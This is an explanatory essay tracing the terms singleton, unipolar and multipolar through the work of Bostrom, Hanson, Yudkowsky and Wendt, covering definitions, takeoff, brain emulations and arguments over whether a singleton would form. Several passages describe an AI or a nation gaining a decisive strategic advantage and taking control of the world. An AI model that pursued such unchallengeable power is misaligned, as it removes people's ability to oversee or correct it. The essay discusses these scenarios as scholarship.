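# Singleton, Unipolar and Multipolar: Where AI Risk Writing Got Its Words for Who Holds Power

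## The terms and the question they answer

Writers on AI risk sort possible futures by how many agencies hold power once machines have surpassed people at intellectual work. An agency here is anything that makes decisions and can carry them out, such as a government, a company, a machine, or a group of people who act as one. If a single agency holds the most power and nobody can challenge it, they speak of a singleton, or of a unipolar outcome. If several agencies remain and none controls the rest, they call the outcome multipolar.

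The terms describe whether one agency or several will decide the future after machines surpass people. The number alone doesn't determine much else. A single agency in control might be a machine or an elected parliament, and people might live well or badly under either.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who coined "singleton", explained in a mailing-list post why he thought the question worth asking. He was writing about the singularity, the list's name for the arrival of minds smarter than human ones. Another subscriber, Eliezer Yudkowsky, held that whatever came after the singularity could take care of itself. Bostrom (1998) disagreed, writing that, for all anyone knew, several different futures might follow, and human choices beforehand might determine which one did. He wanted to understand the possibilities so that people could try to bring about the one they liked best.

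### The basic notions

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", a phrase from Bostrom's 2014 book, as quoted in the forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*. A machine that outdid the best chemists, generals, investors and diplomats at their own trades would qualify, but a chess program would not, however well it played.

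When the online magazine Edge asked its contributors what would change everything, Bostrom (2009) sent in a short answer called *Superintelligence*, the title he used again for his book some years later. He listed several advantages that machines might have over brains. An artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one. Programmers can copy an artificial mind, and each copy starts with everything its predecessor had learned. He expected a superintelligence to develop new technologies quickly, including weapons of all kinds, and to be very good at planning and persuading people. These abilities are why questions about superintelligence lead to the question of who holds power.

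Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. In the fastest version that Bostrom described, someone builds a "seed AI", a program capable enough to improve its own design. It writes a smarter version of itself, which does the same, and each round takes less time than the last, so the whole transition may take weeks or hours. A slow takeoff might last several decades, with dozens of firms and governments each making their machines somewhat better every year and nobody getting far ahead. Bostrom contrasted a transition that is "abrupt and singular" with one that is "more gradual and multi-polar". He used "multi-polar" to describe the transition itself, but most later writing uses it to describe the world afterward.

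A brain emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer and behaves as the original would. Older texts call it an upload, and the economist Robin Hanson later shortened "emulation" to "em". To make one, engineers would scan a brain slice by slice and build a detailed three-dimensional map of its neurons and their connections. They would also need a good model of how each small part changes its state in response to its neighbours. If the map and models are good enough, the emulation should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain.

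Nobody has to understand how the brain thinks to upload one. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the job to porting software, where a programmer moving a program to a new machine needs to know the language it is written in but not how it works. One of his examples is an upload who practises contract law. A copy of her needs no childhood or law school and can start earning as soon as somebody pays for the hardware.

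An emulation has the abilities of the person whose brain engineers scanned, so it is not by definition a superintelligence, though it may run many times faster than that brain and people might later enhance it. Emulations matter here because they offer a second way for machines to catch up with people. These machines would be, in a sense, people themselves, and there may be a great many of them.

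A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. The first examples in *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) are a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a friendly superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. The present world is not a singleton. States make treaties and join the United Nations, but no authority above them can reliably overrule the strongest states.

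In AI risk writing, a unipolar outcome is a future in which one agency has gained control and formed a singleton. In the usual scenarios, that agency first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum essay, describes one nation using such a lead to take control. In the essay, the lead might be so large that the nation could disable other countries' militaries, including their nuclear arsenals, and suffer minimal retaliation.

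"Singleton" and "unipolar outcome" are closely related terms with different uses. A singleton is a kind of political order that could in principle arise by treaty in a world without AI. "Unipolar outcome" refers to the end state of a particular scenario about AI.

A multipolar outcome is a future in which several agencies hold power after the arrival of superintelligence and none controls the rest. One example would be a world where two governments and three companies each own superintelligent machines, and trade, bargain and compete for decades without any of them winning. *Multipolar Scenarios*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this writing appears, defines the term negatively, as a scenario "where no single AI or agent takes over the world". That definition covers both the five owners and an economy of billions of brain emulations with nobody in charge.

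Power may end up with one actor or several, or there may be nobody left to hold it. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* lists existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin, as a third stable outcome alongside the unipolar and the multipolar.

The "polar" words come from the study of relations between states, where scholars count the great powers and call the system unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. *Unrest Assured*, an article in the journal *International Security*, cites Kenneth Waltz's "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) and William Wohlforth's "The Stability of a Unipolar World" (1999). The words remain in daily use in that field, and the Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* opens with a dispute between political scientists and heads of government over whether the world is still unipolar.

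### Three authors

Three people did most of the early work with these ideas, and they came to it from different directions.

In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, proposed "a philosophy whose aim is prediction". He argued that fast technological change had made many questions about the future urgent and that philosophers had useful training for them. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he applied the idea to puzzles such as the lack of any sign of extraterrestrial life. He was at Yale when he published *Existential Risks* (2002), and by 2005 he was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* describes his fears in their simplest form as evolutionary, in that a smarter competitor might outmatch humanity. He sometimes compares the fortunes of people and gorillas.

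Eliezer Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no university training. Around 2000 he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, which he presented as the first attempt to sketch a complete path to superhuman intelligence. He said there that he intended to spend his life making it real. In July 2000 he helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He became known for his concern with what he called Friendliness, the problem of designing a machine whose goals are good for people. In 2002, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* cited Yudkowsky's "Friendly AI" for the suggestion that a friendly superintelligence could be a singleton.

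Robin Hanson is a professor of economics at George Mason University, with a master's degree in physics and a doctorate in economics. Before that he spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext at Lockheed and NASA, according to the moderator of a talk he gave on the economics of emulations. He asks what happens to wages, population and human values when employers can copy a worker as easily as a file. His conclusions tend to startle people. *Book Review* (2016), a review of *The Age of Em* on the blog Slate Star Codex, quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, whose standard reaction to Hanson's latest research is "No way! Impossible!", after which he thinks about it for years.

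### The dates

The main texts, in order:

- 1994: Hanson publishes "If Uploads Come First" in *Extropy*, a magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology. The essay carries the date 8 March.
- 1998: Bostrom uses "singleton" in posts to the Extropians mailing list, which drew on the same circle of readers, on 8 September and 22 November.
- 2002: The *Journal of Evolution and Technology* publishes Bostrom's "Existential Risks" in March. The singleton comes up in the appendix.
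- 2005: Bostrom writes "What is a Singleton?", a note of a few pages. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* prints it in 2006.
- 2008: Hanson and Yudkowsky debate the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias in the last months of the year. Much of the argument is about "foom", a takeoff so fast and so local that it leaves the rest of the world behind.
- 2014: Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appears, with a chapter called "Multipolar scenarios".
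- 2016: Hanson's book *The Age of Em* appears, a full-length picture of a society of emulations.

According to LessWrong's page on the 2008 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued the same themes in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, MIRI collected the exchange in an ebook in 2013, and Hanson returned to the subject in another post in 2014.

The word "singleton" is older than 2005, the date people usually give it, which is when its best-known definition appeared. Bostrom noted in 2005 that he was writing up some informal remarks from 2002, and he had already used the word on the mailing list in 1998. His post of 8 September that year suggests that it wasn't new even then, since he introduces the definition with "I defined a singleton as" and points to a "bulky but very unfinished" paper on his website. By late November he still had not finished the paper, and he told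 the list that he was "still looking for a really good definition" and hoped to get to it over Christmas.

The September post was a reply to Yudkowsky. That month people on the list were arguing about the singularity as described by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who joined in himself. Hanson's university web page has fifteen of the messages, in which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debate, among other things, whether people could understand their successors. In the November post, Bostrom explained what he meant by a singleton with the help of a paper by Hanson about a wasteful race to colonize space, and a few lines later he disagreed with Yudkowsky. Bostrom, Hanson and Yudkowsky were thus in the same conversation ten years before the debate on Overcoming Bias.

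## The singleton as Bostrom defined it, 1998 to 2006

Bostrom's post of 8 September 1998 came two days into a discussion Hanson organized. Hanson wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. From 6 to 20 September, Vinge and the commenters argued on the Extropians list with anyone who wanted to join.

### The posts of 1998

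Yudkowsky had sent the list some scenarios. In the first, "leakage", any superintelligence promptly escapes from our universe and leaves the human world as it was. He added that this included Bostrom's "noncompetitive ecology". Bostrom supposed that he meant the singleton thesis and objected to the label, because a singleton could let its own members fight ruthlessly. He defined a singleton as "a power which does not face any external competition" and is limited only by physical nature and the standards it sets for itself.

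This first version requires only that a power have no rival outside it. An empire whose nobles fight one another would qualify, as long as no second empire exists. The definition also sets no minimum size, so read literally it would include a tribe on an island that nobody else can reach, which can't be what Bostrom meant. He separately predicted that a permanent singleton will form in the "non-distant future". The definition itself doesn't require permanence, so a power that ruled alone for a decade and then broke up would still have been a singleton while it lasted.

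In his post to the list on 22 November, Bostrom (1998) clarified the concept without redefining it. A singleton need not have one mind, and might contain many independent ones, including human minds. It had "more to do with global efficiency", which he illustrated with an example from Hanson's paper. In a race to colonize space, selection favours colonists who put all their resources into sending out more probes, so the resources of space go into racing. Bostrom held that a world with a singleton would not do this, because it is wasteful for the world as a whole. He said the hypothesis did not specify what the singleton would be efficient for. Any of a large number of global goals would do, such as letting humans and posthumans pursue their own goals without coercion.

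Efficiency is an odder test than the absence of rivals. A world dictator who wasted half of all resources through incompetence would be a singleton under the September definition, but not under a strict reading of the November remarks. Bostrom probably meant only the waste caused by competition. Colonists who slow down lose out to those who don't, so none of them can end the race alone, even if they all find it pointless. A single power could end it, even if it was bad at most other things. Bostrom kept this narrower idea in the 2006 note, where he wrote that all singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, an ability that an incompetent dictator could have but use badly.

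A week after the November post, another subscriber, Peter McCluskey (1998), proposed a plainer name, "Noncoercive world government", for what Bostrom had described. He added that if "noncoercive" and "government" sound odd together, that probably reflected how hard it would be to satisfy all of Bostrom's desires.

Bostrom replied the same day that being free from coercion doesn't mean having all your desires satisfied. He seems to have thought that McCluskey meant the desires of people living under a singleton, when McCluskey more likely meant what Bostrom wanted from the concept. Bostrom's example answered the complaint anyway. If people existed as uploads, the singleton could arrange their world so that they were physically unable to injure one another or steal, and so that no group could forcibly keep another from entering a voluntary community. Police wouldn't have to threaten anybody,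 because the forbidden acts would be impossible.

McCluskey could have replied that this is the most complete government imaginable, since the uploads did not choose the physics of their world and whoever set it up could have done so differently. Still, his name for the concept was too narrow. Freedom from coercion was only one of the goals Bostrom thought a singleton might adopt, and a singleton with a cruel goal would fit the concept just as well.

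Yudkowsky's "Sysop" scenario, from about 2000, is close to the example of the uploads. The Sysop, short for "system operator", is a superintelligence that runs the environment people live in, much as an operating system runs a computer, and refuses to carry out any act that would violate another person's rights. Bostrom's posts on the singleton are about two years older, so the scenario can't be a forerunner of the idea, though people sometimes treat it as one. The Sysop is also more specific. It is a particular design, which Yudkowsky meant to be benevolent, and if it had no rival within reach, it would be one of many kinds of singleton.

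### The idea before the word

The idea of a single power in charge of everything predates 1998 by decades. In a timeline of thinking about machine superintelligence, Muehlhauser (2012) listed Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) under the lesson that an arms race might well converge on a singleton. In the novel, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it can take control of the planet. Muehlhauser applied the word "singleton" to the novel in retrospect.

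A better candidate for a forerunner is the "leading force" in Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, a mid-1980s book about molecular nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of things atom by atom. Bostrom cited the book in 2006 when he described how one agency might get a decisive lead through a technological breakthrough and use it to keep everyone else from catching up. But a leading force still has rivals, who may be armed and gaining on it, whereas a singleton by the 1998 definition has no competitors. Drexler's phrase is therefore closer to what Bostrom later called a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which somebody might go on to form a singleton.

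Bostrom had also imagined such a world without using the word. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, he told a story, which he admitted was "somewhat ludicrous", about two religions, A and B. In every civilization similar to ours, one or the other arises, with roughly equal probability. Its followers are zealous and adaptable, and they use drugs and implanted electrodes to keep their own members and win converts. These methods work better as the religion grows stronger, and it soon dominates the Earth. It then starts converting the cosmos, perhaps into giant centrifuges that spin trillions of inscriptions in praise of its god.

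Either religion would meet the September 1998 definition, since it would have no competitors left. Bostrom didn't call the religions singletons, even though he last revised the paper eleven days after the September post. He used them to argue that a civilization's future might have only a few possible end states, which would make it easier to predict.

### One independent agent

Bostrom's 2002 definition of a singleton came from an argument about evolution. In the appendix to *Existential Risks*, he needed a name for a world able to steer its own evolution, and he defined a singleton as an organization with "only one independent agent" at its highest level. He developed the argument further in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004).

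The new wording added levels, so it handles the feuding dukes more neatly than the first version did. Any number of nations, companies and families can exist lower down, each with its own aims, provided that one agent is above them all. The word "independent" replaces the earlier condition that there be no competition. A province may run its own schools and police, but it isn't independent if the capital can overrule it.

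The 2002 definition did not yet specify what the agent at the top must be able to do. A world president whose orders every general ignored would still occupy the highest level of organization on paper, and the definition gives no explicit reason to exclude her.

In the same paper, Bostrom described several worlds ruled by a single power but did not call them singletons at that point. In one, a small group controls the first superintelligence and forms a world government that reflects only its own values. In another, a religious or ecological movement takes over the world and uses surveillance or mind control to put down revolts, and technological progress stops for good. Bostrom classed both as existential disasters. He introduced the term "singleton" in the appendix, where he presented a single agent at the top as the remedy for a problem and gave a democratic world government and a friendly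 superintelligence as examples. A reader could have concluded that singletons were good by definition, but in the 2006 note Bostrom stated that they could be good, bad or neutral.

### The agency and its two powers

The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with only one member. In the 2006 note, Bostrom applied it to a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, the agency could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and could exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and who gets which territory.

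The world president whose generals disobey him now fails both conditions. The definition also covers internal threats for the first time. An emperor may still let his dukes feud, but he does not head a singleton if one of them could overthrow him. Both conditions require only the ability to act, so an agency that could levy taxes everywhere but chooses not to still qualifies.

Bostrom introduced the powers with the phrase "Among its powers would be", which could mean either that a world must have them to count as a singleton or that he expected any singleton to have them. The rest of this section treats them as requirements, because without them the definition is no stricter than the 2002 one.

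Bostrom also used the word a little loosely. He defined a singleton as a world order, but later in the note he wrote of "a singleton that is a superintelligent machine", which applies the word to the ruler instead. The difference is usually harmless, but it matters when one ruler replaces another. If a second machine destroys the first and rules in its place, the old agency is gone, but the world again has a single agency at the top. Someone who claims that a singleton would last forever needs to say whether they mean the ruler or only the arrangement.

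### Testing the definition

A democratic world republic is a singleton if its institutions can enforce their decisions. It can hold elections and still qualify, because the republic stays supreme when a party loses office. The voters or their representatives can set the singleton's goals. A republic from which a nuclear-armed province could secede at will would not be a singleton, however democratic it was, so Bostrom was right to write only that a world republic "could be" a kind of singleton.

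A singleton must be able to prevent any internal threat, but dictators can fall to coups. Whether a world dictatorship qualifies can therefore depend on whether the agency is the dictator or the regime. A dictator who has to worry about his bodyguards would not meet the definition, though his regime might survive a palace coup with nothing important changed. No dictator in history could have prevented every internal threat even within his own borders, but Bostrom thought that surveillance and mind control might one day make this possible.

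A superintelligence counts as a singleton only if it is too powerful for anyone to stop, and it makes no difference whether it is friendly or hostile. Bostrom also pointed out that such a machine might be almost impossible to detect in daily life. It might guarantee everyone's security, do a few minimal jobs of government and otherwise leave people alone. People could then live in a singleton for generations and believe that their world had many independent powers.

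A transcending upload is an upload who has become superintelligent through enhancement, a process Bostrom had described in 2002. It resembles the self-improvement of a seed AI but starts with a person. If it happens suddenly, she gets far ahead of everyone else, who remain at a roughly human level, and she can then stop anyone else from uploading. Once she dominates the world, she is clearly a singleton, at least while there is only one of her. If she makes a million copies of herself, the November remarks suggest that they could still form one singleton, since a singleton need not be a single mind. They would stop being one if they diverged and began to compete for control.

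Bostrom also wrote that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations are within reach. Such a government could control every town on the planet and still stop being a singleton if a Mars colony won its independence. He allowed that many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. It is hard to tell from the note whether two civilizations fifty light years apart would each count as a singleton if they could exchange messages but not send fleets.

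The terms "singleton" and "world government" therefore overlap only in part. Bostrom called a world government, in the ordinary sense, one type of singleton among many, but his colony example shows that some world governments are not singletons. The upload and the nearly invisible machine are singletons that few people would call governments. Bostrom warned readers not to assume that every singleton would have the habits of a large human bureaucracy, such as rigidity, inefficiency and micromanagement, though some would.

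### Shared values and a moral code

His last two cases have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals and cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Bostrom counted these values, together with everyone who holds them, as an "agency" in his broad sense. In the other, a single self-enforcing moral code spreads across the world.

The case of shared values goes back to *Predictions from Philosophy?*, where Bostrom discussed a "strong convergence hypothesis" as a possible reason why nobody has seen aliens. Every civilization may soon build machines much smarter than its members, and those machines may all discover the same sound reason not to spread through space. The civilizations never have to meet, because each reaches that conclusion independently. The 2006 argument required more of convergence, since it had to turn many actors within reach of one another into a single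 agency.

Shared values alone don't do that. Two kings who both want Milan have the same goal and will fight over it. Even people who want the same thing for the world as a whole may disagree about how to get it, or may need to pick one of several equally good plans, as drivers have to agree on a side of the road. Somebody or something has to choose, and Bostrom did not describe how the converged cultures would do this or how they would deal with a group that stopped sharing the values.

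The moral code, the better worked-out case, tells its followers to give one another preferential treatment. Suppose there are a hundred trading houses, and the followers deal only with one another. An outsider loses little by ignoring the code when ten houses follow it, but loses most of the market when ninety do, so even a house that doesn't care about the code has a selfish reason to adopt it. This works only if the houses can check on each other, because otherwise the best policy is to profess the code and cheat. Bostrom stated that enough agents must accept the code, that monitoring and enforcement must be sufficiently feasible, and that the code must be prescriptive enough to produce "effectively coordinated goal-oriented behavior at the level of world society".

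A critic would say that with these two cases the definition is no longer about who decides. If a common creed can be a decision-making agency, then perhaps so can a good set of treaties among two hundred sovereign states, and "singleton" would mean little more than a world that coordinates well. Bostrom's main argument for a good singleton was that it could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies may be unable to solve. If any world that solves them counts as a singleton, that argument is circular. The critic might add that a code can't decide anything. When a new weapon appears that the code doesn't cover, somebody has to extend it, and a code with a procedure for that is close to being a constitution with a government.

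A defender would answer that requiring the two powers keeps the class from including everything. Two hundred states that keep their treaties this year are coordinated, but if any of them can withdraw next year and rearm, nothing in that world can prevent threats to the arrangement, so it isn't a singleton. The breadth was also deliberate. Bostrom thought that a species able to solve its global coordination problems may develop very differently in the long run from one that can't, and he wanted one term for that ability, whatever structure provides it. Whether a parliament forbids a wasteful race into space or a universal code makes it unprofitable matters little to someone asking if the race will happen. Bostrom had already denied in 1998 that a singleton needs unity of mind, so he didn't stretch the concept later to fit awkward examples.

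The defender has the stronger case on the moral code, and the critic has the stronger case on shared values. A code that punishes defectors has a substitute for the first power, though it still needs a way to handle surprises. Shared values provide no such enforcement until somebody adds an institution or a code, and then that addition is what makes the singleton. We can sort doubtful cases by asking what would happen if people in a large and well-armed part of the world changed their minds. The world passes Bostrom's first test if everyone else could reliably stop them, but it is only harmonious if everyone would just have to hope that the change didn't happen.

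Even where the defender is right, the breadth of the definition makes the singleton hypothesis less informative. The hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, and any one of these very different worlds would make it true. That makes it easier to believe, but someone who accepts it still doesn't know whether to expect rule by a parliament, a machine or a shared creed.

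## Why a singleton might form, and whether it would be good

The singleton hypothesis is a prediction, so a person can believe it and still dread the result. Whether a good singleton would be better than a world of many powers is a separate question. Bostrom discussed both in the 2006 note and thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

### Four grounds for the prediction

Bostrom began with the history of how people have organized themselves, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and more recently multinational organizations and regional alliances. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, described a similar trend in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), citing an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units 5,000 years ago, most of them tribes,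 compared with about 190 states today.

On those figures the number has halved about every 430 years. At the same average pace, the remaining states would need more than 3,000 years to merge into one, and Wendt admitted that their number has gone up since the Second World War. The last step may also be harder than the earlier ones, because it lacks one of the reasons for merging. A kingdom that absorbed its neighbours became safer from the kingdoms beyond them, but a world state would have nobody beyond it. The latest items in Bostrom's series don't support his argument much either, because an alliance is larger than a nation but usually can't overrule its strongest members.

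New technologies might make a singleton easier to form. Bostrom mentioned surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and AI. He also said cryptography could have the opposite effect, since it may make people harder for a central authority to control as more of life moves online. Technologies that strengthen central control would also probably reach many governments. Lie detectors that let a world ruler expose plotters would also help the president of a small country find collaborators recruited by a larger neighbour. Because such tools protect any regime that already exists, they help a singleton survive more than they help create one.

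A singleton might also form through a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology, a possibility for which Bostrom cited Drexler. Whoever held the lead would need both the means and the will to shut everyone else out. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945, and it didn't prevent the Soviet Union from building one. A defender of Bostrom could fairly answer that superintelligence would be a much larger lead than a few bombs, and that a machine may have fewer scruples than President Truman. But then the prediction depends on how large a lead AI will give to whoever is ahead, which Bostrom didn't estimate in the note.

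Bostrom's last reason for thinking a singleton might form is that people may come to want one, especially after a catastrophe, if only a singleton can prevent arms races and other disasters. He pointed out that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war. But the demand achieved little, since governments let members leave the League and gave five members of the United Nations a veto. Bostrom allowed that resistance might make a singleton less likely if its drawbacks and risks outweighed its benefits.

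The decisive lead is the strongest of the four reasons because it needs nobody's consent. The arguments from history and demand both seem to stop applying where the strongest states would have to give up their independence. The word "eventually" in the hypothesis also helps Bostrom, though less than it appears to. A singleton can form in any century in which everyone is still within reach of everyone else, but once independent colonists leave for other stars at close to the speed of light, no government on Earth could catch them, and the chance may be gone.

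### Wendt's world state

Wendt reached a similar conclusion without appealing to superintelligence. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, described him as perhaps the most influential theorist of international relations in America. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt guessed that a world state would emerge within 100 to 200 years, though he added that his argument did not depend on the date.

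Alexander Wendt defined a state as an organization with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence within a society. A world state could leave armies, culture and economic policy to the present countries, as long as it could make binding decisions about force. A fully integrated European Union that covered the whole planet would qualify. Such a state could prevent secession, so it would nearly be a singleton, though Bostrom's definition of a singleton does not require legitimacy.

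Wendt argued that anarchy, which in his field means the absence of any authority above states, leads to its own end. States that can't count on anyone else for protection look for better weapons. Rivals copy whatever works, and war becomes more destructive until no state can keep its people safe. Wendt took much of this from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, but he didn't think it was enough to end anarchy. Nuclear powers deter one another, so they may prefer a permanent standoff to giving up their sovereignty. Even if all of them would be safer under a common power, each may distrust the others too much to submit first. The same difficulty applies to Bostrom's argument from demand.

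To get past it, Wendt borrowed an idea from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to recognize them as having rights and standing, and they will fight and sometimes die for this. A master gets little satisfaction from a slave's recognition, because he thinks the slave's opinion is worthless. In the long run, then, only equal and mutual recognition is stable.

Wendt described five stages, ending in a world state. In a system of states, governments don't recognize one another and war is always possible. In a society of states, they respect one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. In a world society, they settle disputes peacefully, though none has to help another that is attacked. Under collective security, they all defend each other, but any member can still withdraw and rearm. Only the fifth stage, a world state, removes that weakness. Countries may slide back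 at any stage, but Wendt claimed they would eventually move forward again.

The political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) objected to Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. He argued in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* that Wendt both neglects human agency and relies on it. Wendt had helped to found constructivism, a school that emphasizes how states make their own world through shared ideas, so it was strange for him to defend a fixed outcome. Shannon also thought that talk of inevitability distracts from the conditions that could make a world state possible.

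The objection is strongest where Wendt discusses the great powers. He expected them to join a world state because smaller countries and groups such as al-Qaeda would get more destructive weapons, and he said that rational great powers should join. But governments often fail to do what they should, and a great power might instead respond with better defences or a harsher occupation. Wendt's argument therefore makes a world state more likely, but not inevitable.

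By 2015 Wendt had come to think his prediction also needed a moral argument. Liberal democrats believe that power should answer to the people it affects, yet each state claims the right to decide alone which foreigners it may kill. He thought this contradiction would make even a peaceful world of democracies unstable. If he is right, a world state would form partly because it is desirable. The argument works only if the people who find a world state desirable have the power to build one, and it doesn't support a prediction that a machine will take over against everyone's wishes.

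### The evolutionary whimper

Bostrom listed several benefits of a good singleton. It could prevent a wasteful race to colonize space, as well as arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. It could keep one state or person from using a technological lead to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. Bostrom's point was that a singleton created beforehand could share the gains more equally than one the winner might form. It could also steer evolution away from results that nobody would want.

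He set out the worry about evolution step by step in the appendix to *Existential Risks*. A "whimper", in that paper, is a future in which an advanced civilization arises but gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything we value. Bostrom went through eleven steps, which he offered as a suggestive narrative and not as a proof. They come down to six premises:

1. Digital minds can reproduce almost instantly if they have the resources, and can redesign themselves, so they may evolve very quickly.
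2. The activities we value may not be the ones that compete best.
3. "Hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive things they value, lose ground to those who don't.
4. Unless someone enforces property rights almost perfectly, the hobbyists eventually die out.
5. The only way to save them may be to change the pressures of selection on purpose, for example by taxing everyone else.
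6. This works only if no society can opt out, which may require a single independent agent at the highest level.

If no singleton forms, and competition doesn't happen to favour what we value, a whimper may follow.

A small difference in saving is enough to start the process. Suppose half of all uploads reinvest everything and grow richer by 10 percent a year, while the other half spend a little on music and grow richer by 9 percent. After a century, the musicians are over 5,000 times richer than they were, but the others have two and a half times as much as the musicians. After five centuries, the musicians own about one percent of everything. Bostrom distinguished this loss of share from a loss in absolute terms, which would end in extinction.

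### Burning the cosmic commons

Bostrom linked this argument to the economic model of a space race that he had used in 1998 to explain what a singleton was. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined "seeds" that land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch new seeds. He assumed that colonies act independently and have varied values, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an oasis before settling it, so the first seed to arrive gets it. It is hard to see how anyone would police travellers moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

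Let N be the number of seeds a colony launches, and A the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. At the front of the wave, where every oasis is still empty, a colony has N/A successors on average. If N/A is greater than 1, some colonists could launch a little sooner or fly a little farther and still keep up their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new front. The front is stable only when N/A equals 1 at the highest average speed any strategy can sustain, so all the surplus goes into speed.

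If each colony at the front launches a thousand seeds and 999 die on the way, each colony leaves one successor. A colony that uses a tenth of its seed-building resources for music launches only 900 seeds, so at the same speed it leaves 0.9 successors on average. After twenty generations, its line has shrunk to about an eighth of its original size. It can slow down to keep its numbers up, but then others reach the empty stars first.

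Hanson compared the wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His model, meant to explain why we see no aliens, allows for large quiet regions full of unused resources, so the title slightly overstates the damage. Bostrom cited the model as a prediction of what would happen without a singleton, which is more than Hanson had shown. In the 1998 paper, Hanson assumed that colonies don't coordinate and left coordination among them for later research. He didn't argue that only a single agency could coordinate them. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the mix of colonists would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

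### Replies to the premises

Digital minds could probably multiply quickly, but that doesn't mean they would evolve quickly. Natural selection needs variation, and a computer can check each copy against the original bit by bit to catch any changes. A mind could make a million copies that share its values and let them change only their methods. But selection would still act on any differences among the first minds, so a few that cared only about growth might come to outnumber the rest.

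The second premise is harder to dispute because it is such a modest claim. A critic can point out that play evolved, presumably because it was useful, and that curiosity or friendship may remain useful among uploads. Bostrom agreed about play but replied that nothing guarantees the same luck in the future, when the most competitive activities may not even involve consciousness.

Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who have both written about AI and the long-run future, disputed the third premise around 2012 and 2013, arguing that agents with other values can compete while giving up little. Shulman imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people who lead happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can postpone the happy lives, colonize as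 single-mindedly as the Locusts, and start enjoying themselves once they have secured their territory.

The speed of light also limits what the Locusts gain from extra effort. If their ships average 99.9 percent of light speed and the Eudaimonians' ships average 99 percent, the Eudaimonians can cover about 97 percent as much space in the same time. In Hanson's model even that difference could be decisive, because fast and slow colonists race for the same stars over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, contrasts his model with one in which colonists travel very long distances in a few generations, so selection would have less opportunity to act and competition might favour different strategies.

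For patience to work, the Eudaimonians must keep their values intact until the race ends and be able to hold on to what they have once they start spending. If the race never ends, they never get to enjoy anything.

That depends on the fourth premise, about property. Bostrom conceded that if property were secure, hobbyists would lose only their share, which may or may not count as a disaster. He thought that perfect enforcement over cosmic distances would be hard. But owners don't need perfect enforcement if defence takes far fewer resources than attack. A colony that can protect its star with a small part of its resources can use the rest as it likes, whatever its neighbours do. Hanson's model doesn't support Bostrom's argument here, because in it the first seed to land keeps the oasis, and the waste comes from the race for empty stars. To show that hobbyists would go extinct and not just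 hold a shrinking share, Bostrom also needs conquest or theft.

A critic of the last two premises can answer that independent powers might control selection by treaty, agreeing to tax the fastest growers and inspect one another. Bostrom doubted in *Existential Risks* that treaties could bind everyone. A few unscrupulous countries might go ahead with a dangerous technology anyway, and bargaining might make it impossible to buy off every holdout even if everyone would gain from a deal.

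With self-replicating weapons, one violation could be fatal, but cheating in a race to grow would be less dangerous. At the rates in the earlier example, a cheat who began with one percent of all resources would need about five centuries to catch up with everyone else combined, so the other members would have plenty of time to notice and respond. They would have much less time if the cheat sent fast ships toward empty stars, so the treaty would have to stop the ships before they left.

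Bostrom could say that a treaty this effective would itself be a singleton, like the self-enforcing moral code, and that a weaker one could fail if its members withdrew. But a treaty might bind states firmly on one subject and leave the rest to them. States could, for example, jointly police launches into deep space while keeping control of their own taxes and territory. This would prevent the race without giving anyone the effective control over the world's major features that a singleton requires. It is uncertain whether states could keep this up for thousands of years, but the argument supports only lasting limits on a few kinds of competition, which are much less than a singleton.

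### If a singleton goes bad

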